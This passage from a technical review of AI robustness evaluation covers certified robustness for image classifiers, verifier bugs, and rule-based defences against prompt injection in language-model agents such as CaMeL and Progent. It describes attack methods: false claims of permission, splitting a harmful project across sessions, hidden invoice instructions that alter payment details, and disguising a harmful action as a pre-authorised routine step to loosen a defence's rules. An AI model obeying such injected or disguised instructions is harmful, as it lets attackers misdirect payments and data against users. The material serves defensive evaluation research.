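The logs contain attacks on current defences, so we cannot use them to predict how people would attack better ones. Attackers have no reason to use optimised strings or searches with hundreds of queries while easier methods work. If developers made models check claims of permission, some attackers would give up and others would try something harder. The logs are therefore not evidence that research on these harder methods is wasted.

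A defence that resists elaborate attacks may still fail against simple ones. An optimised string and a false claim of permission exploit different weaknesses, so a defence can stop the first without affecting the second. R2D2 similarly resisted the token-swapping attack used in its training but not fluent rewritten requests. A test should therefore begin with plain requests, false claims of permission and public jailbreaks, and then add attacks designed to defeat the defence being tested.

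False claims also make scoring harder. A criminal pretending to be a professional tester can send exactly the same message as a real one. No classifier that sees only the text can tell them apart, so the model will either refuse the tester or help the criminal. Evaluators could instead test whether a system asks for evidence and checks it, for example by confirming that the user controls the website in question.

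Scoring each reply separately also understates the harm when a model delivers a working attack tool and then refuses requests to improve it. Even a test that scores whole conversations can miss the harm if the attacker divides the project across several sessions. To detect it, an evaluator has to judge what the attacker has obtained by the end of the project.

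## Proofs of robustness and what they cover

Re-tests, contests and attackers' logs all depend on what somebody happened to try. A proof of robustness covers every change in the perturbation set, including changes that no attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It bounds robust accuracy from below, while attacks bound it from above:

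certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A better attack can lower the right-hand figure, and a better method of proof can raise the left-hand one.

### How a program proves robustness

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic. The cat picture is an L-infinity distance of 10/3,072 from the toy classifier's boundary, so no smaller L-infinity change can alter its label.

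A program called a verifier can compute the range of values that each neuron in a deep network may take as the input varies. Suppose that an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that two neurons both copy x, and that the score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.15. The true score is always 0.15. A verifier that tracks the two neurons separately computes a range of −0.05 to 0.35 for the score, so it cannot rule out a change of label. If it splits the input range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the score lies between 0.05 and 0.25 in both halves, which proves that the label cannot change.

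Some verifiers stop after a first failure of this kind, even though the network may be robust. Complete verifiers keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample, but the number of pieces can grow so fast that they run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, still combine splitting with fast bounds computed on graphics processors.

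### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different route, which works for networks too large for a verifier. They do not analyse the network f at all. They build a new classifier g around it:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add random noise to each, drawn for every pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
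2. Run f on every noisy copy and count how often it returns each class.
3. Output the most common class.

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

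R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof looks for the f that would suffer most from a change δ. With two classes, this worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under it, the probability of the original class falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to exactly 50%, where the answer can flip. For every other f with the same initial probabilities, the probability stays at least as high after the same change. Since the worst case is a possible classifier, no formula that uses only p_A and p_B could guarantee a larger radius.

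Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower estimate of p_A, and they set p_B to one minus that estimate. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance for each image that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the formula gives only about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 2.5σ with 1,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

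The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network f. It also assumes an exact count of the votes for each class, whereas a system in use would take far fewer copies and decline to answer when the vote is close. An attacker inside the radius can force many refusals by bringing the vote close to a tie, although wrong answers remain very unlikely.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for an L2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Smoothing with normal noise suits L2 limits much better than L-infinity ones. A CIFAR-10 attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an L2 change of about 1.74, so an L2 radius of 0.64 covers L-infinity changes only up to about 3/255.

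### Certified and attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10

For the usual L-infinity limits, the highest certified accuracies come from networks trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues tested several that they describe as state of the art, running the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The table compares three of these networks with the top-ranked network on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues. For the three that Ladner and colleagues tested, the upper bound also includes the images on which the verifier ran out of time.

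| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy is at least | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Certified, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Certified, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| Adversarially trained (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 8/255 | 93.68% | no bound from attacks | 73.71% |

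At 8/255, the certified network is 38 points behind the leader. The verifier settled all but 1.34% of the images, so loose proofs explain almost none of the difference, and the certified network really is weak. Its 35.49% is also 18 points below the average attack-tested score that Bunzel found on the leaderboard. The leader's true robust accuracy could be far below 73.71%, but years of stronger attacks on similar networks have changed such scores very little. Someone who chose the certified network would give up much probable robustness, and 36 points of ordinary accuracy, in return for certainty.

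The two networks at 2/255 show how certified accuracy can mislead. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images. The possible ranges of their true robust accuracy therefore overlap, and either network could be more robust. Across all six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using more than 800 hours of computation without an answer.

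### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and a mistake in it can produce a false proof. Such mistakes are hard to notice because, if one verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the network may be robust or the verifier may be wrong.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. They picked a random change near the edge of the perturbation set and trained a small network to misclassify that one altered input by a tiny margin. At the same time, they trained the network on attacks to classify the other nearby inputs correctly. They kept only the planted counterexamples that both AutoAttack and a very long run of projected gradient descent (PGD) had missed, which left 206 in 26 networks. Any verifier that reports that one of these cases is robust must contain a bug. The cases are also direct evidence that strong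 attacks can miss adversarial examples, although only in networks built to hide them.

Three well-known verifiers reported false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same two networks because they shared a software library. The library calculated bounds for one type of layer as if it always moved across the image in steps as large as its window, so the bounds were wrong when the steps were a different size. Checking one verifier against the other would not have exposed the error, which the library's developers have fixed. The third, a 2023 version of Marabou, gave false proofs for at least 90% of the planted cases in each of three networks, and the cause is unknown. On most of the 26 networks, no verifier reported a false proof.

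The 2026 competition gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. On the main set of benchmarks, α,β-CROWN had 3,164 correct results and one incorrect one, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect ones. The incorrect results include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply it, so not all of them were false proofs. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers' calculations don't account for it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a bug in α,β-CROWN could make the certified accuracies in the table too high.

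### When the true class changes inside the set

A correct proof removes the risk that a search missed an adversarial example in the perturbation set, but the set itself may still be badly chosen. If the set around a picture of a 3 contains a picture that people would call a 5, a network certified to output 3 across the whole set must get the 5 wrong. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others tested how often changes within a certified limit make people see a different digit. They used an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. A program altered another 100 by moving each towards the most similar image of another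 class. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 88% of the hand-edited digits and 37% of the automatically altered ones.

The network mostly kept its original answers, as the proof implied. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited ones, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the 87% figure did not measure how often the network agreed with people about the images in the set.

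Robustness training made this problem worse. On digits that had changed class within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. Also rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, but the network still agreed with people less often than an ordinary one did.

Changing the limit would not fully solve this, because norms are a poor measure of what people notice. A better distance measure would help, but the same paper proves that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

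An MNIST limit of 0.4 is very large, and most CIFAR-10 work uses 8/255, or about 0.03. The problem is smaller there, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label.

### Fixed rules for language-model agents

This kind of proof does not carry over to a chat model's answers, because there is no defined perturbation set or correct labels. Prompt injection against agents is easier to deal with, because ordinary program code can block an action, such as a payment, whatever the model has read.

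CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, separates the plan from the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. A model that is given only the user's request writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the invoice and extracts the two values. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules.

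An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, such as forwarding the user's inbox. It can still change the account number. But the label records that the number came from the invoice, so a rule can block the payment or ask the user to approve it. The guarantee is that injected text cannot cause a tool call that the rules forbid. It depends on four assumptions:

- the system labels the origin of every value correctly;
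- the user's own request is trustworthy, and contains no pasted text from an attacker;
- the rules forbid everything that would do harm;
- every action passes through the interpreter, and the interpreter has no relevant bugs.

CaMeL's guarantee does not cover harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways private information could leak indirectly, one of them through errors that an attacker triggers.

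*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Developers also have to rewrite an existing agent to use CaMeL. It is poorly suited to tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

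### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues point out that designers have mostly tested rule-based defences on fixed attacks, the same method that made many learned defences against prompt injection look strong. They ran an adaptive test of one rule-based defence, Progent, but not of CaMeL. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so an attacker may be able to get that model to permit a harmful action.

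They tried this in their attack by describing the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and averaged the figures over three runs.

| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, fixed attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under the fixed attack, without and with Progent |
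|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because the attack success rate (ASR) fell by nine-tenths with no loss of completed tasks. On Slack the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent now failed at most tasks. The workspace results can't show whether Progent improves security, since no attack worked there even without a defence. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

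The adaptive attack was weaker than the fixed one on average, so it was a weak test of the defence. An attacker who used the better of the two in each setting would have had an average attack success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the reassuring wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used a single handwritten template and no automated search, and they accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They work for a company that develops agent security tools.

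### A proved boundary with a measured defence inside it

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, combines a proof about actions with measurements of text. Every input has one of four trust levels, depending on whether it came from the system's operator, the user, a retrieved document or the web. The design follows three main rules. Anything made from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. The most trusted instruction determines the task. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed trust level.

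With so few levels, a program could check every combination of up to a certain number of inputs. It checked 8,729 combinations and found none in which an untrusted input changed the task or authorised an action. The result extends to any number of inputs because adding another cannot raise the minimum. The proof does not depend on the language model, but it assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rules or carries out the actions.

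The generated text has no such protection. The system tries to reduce the influence of injected instructions on the answer by prompting the model to remove commands from less trusted material and then answer from labelled blocks of what remains. Shkolnikov measured how well this worked on Gemma 4 26B, an open model.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input cannot change the task or authorise an action | Proof, under the assumptions above | No exceptions |
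| The answer does not carry out injected instructions, fixed attacks | Measurement | 94%, compared with 27% without the defence |
| The same, adaptive attacks | Measurement, 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker | 87% |
| The model performs ordinary text tasks well | Measurement, 30 tasks | 73%, compared with 77% without the defence |

The 87% is for the most successful kinds of attacker, which had a budget of ten per scenario. With only 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%. In one failure under the fixed attacks, the model had to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead. A more determined attacker might do better, as re-tests of other text-based defences suggest.

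Shkolnikov also reports that none of 12 adaptive attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded. This is weak evidence on its own, because a system that failed 20% of the time would still pass all 12 independent tests about 7% of the time. The claim about actions therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions. The usefulness tests covered only text tasks such as summaries, so they did not measure how much the action rule would hinder an agent that has to send emails or make payments.
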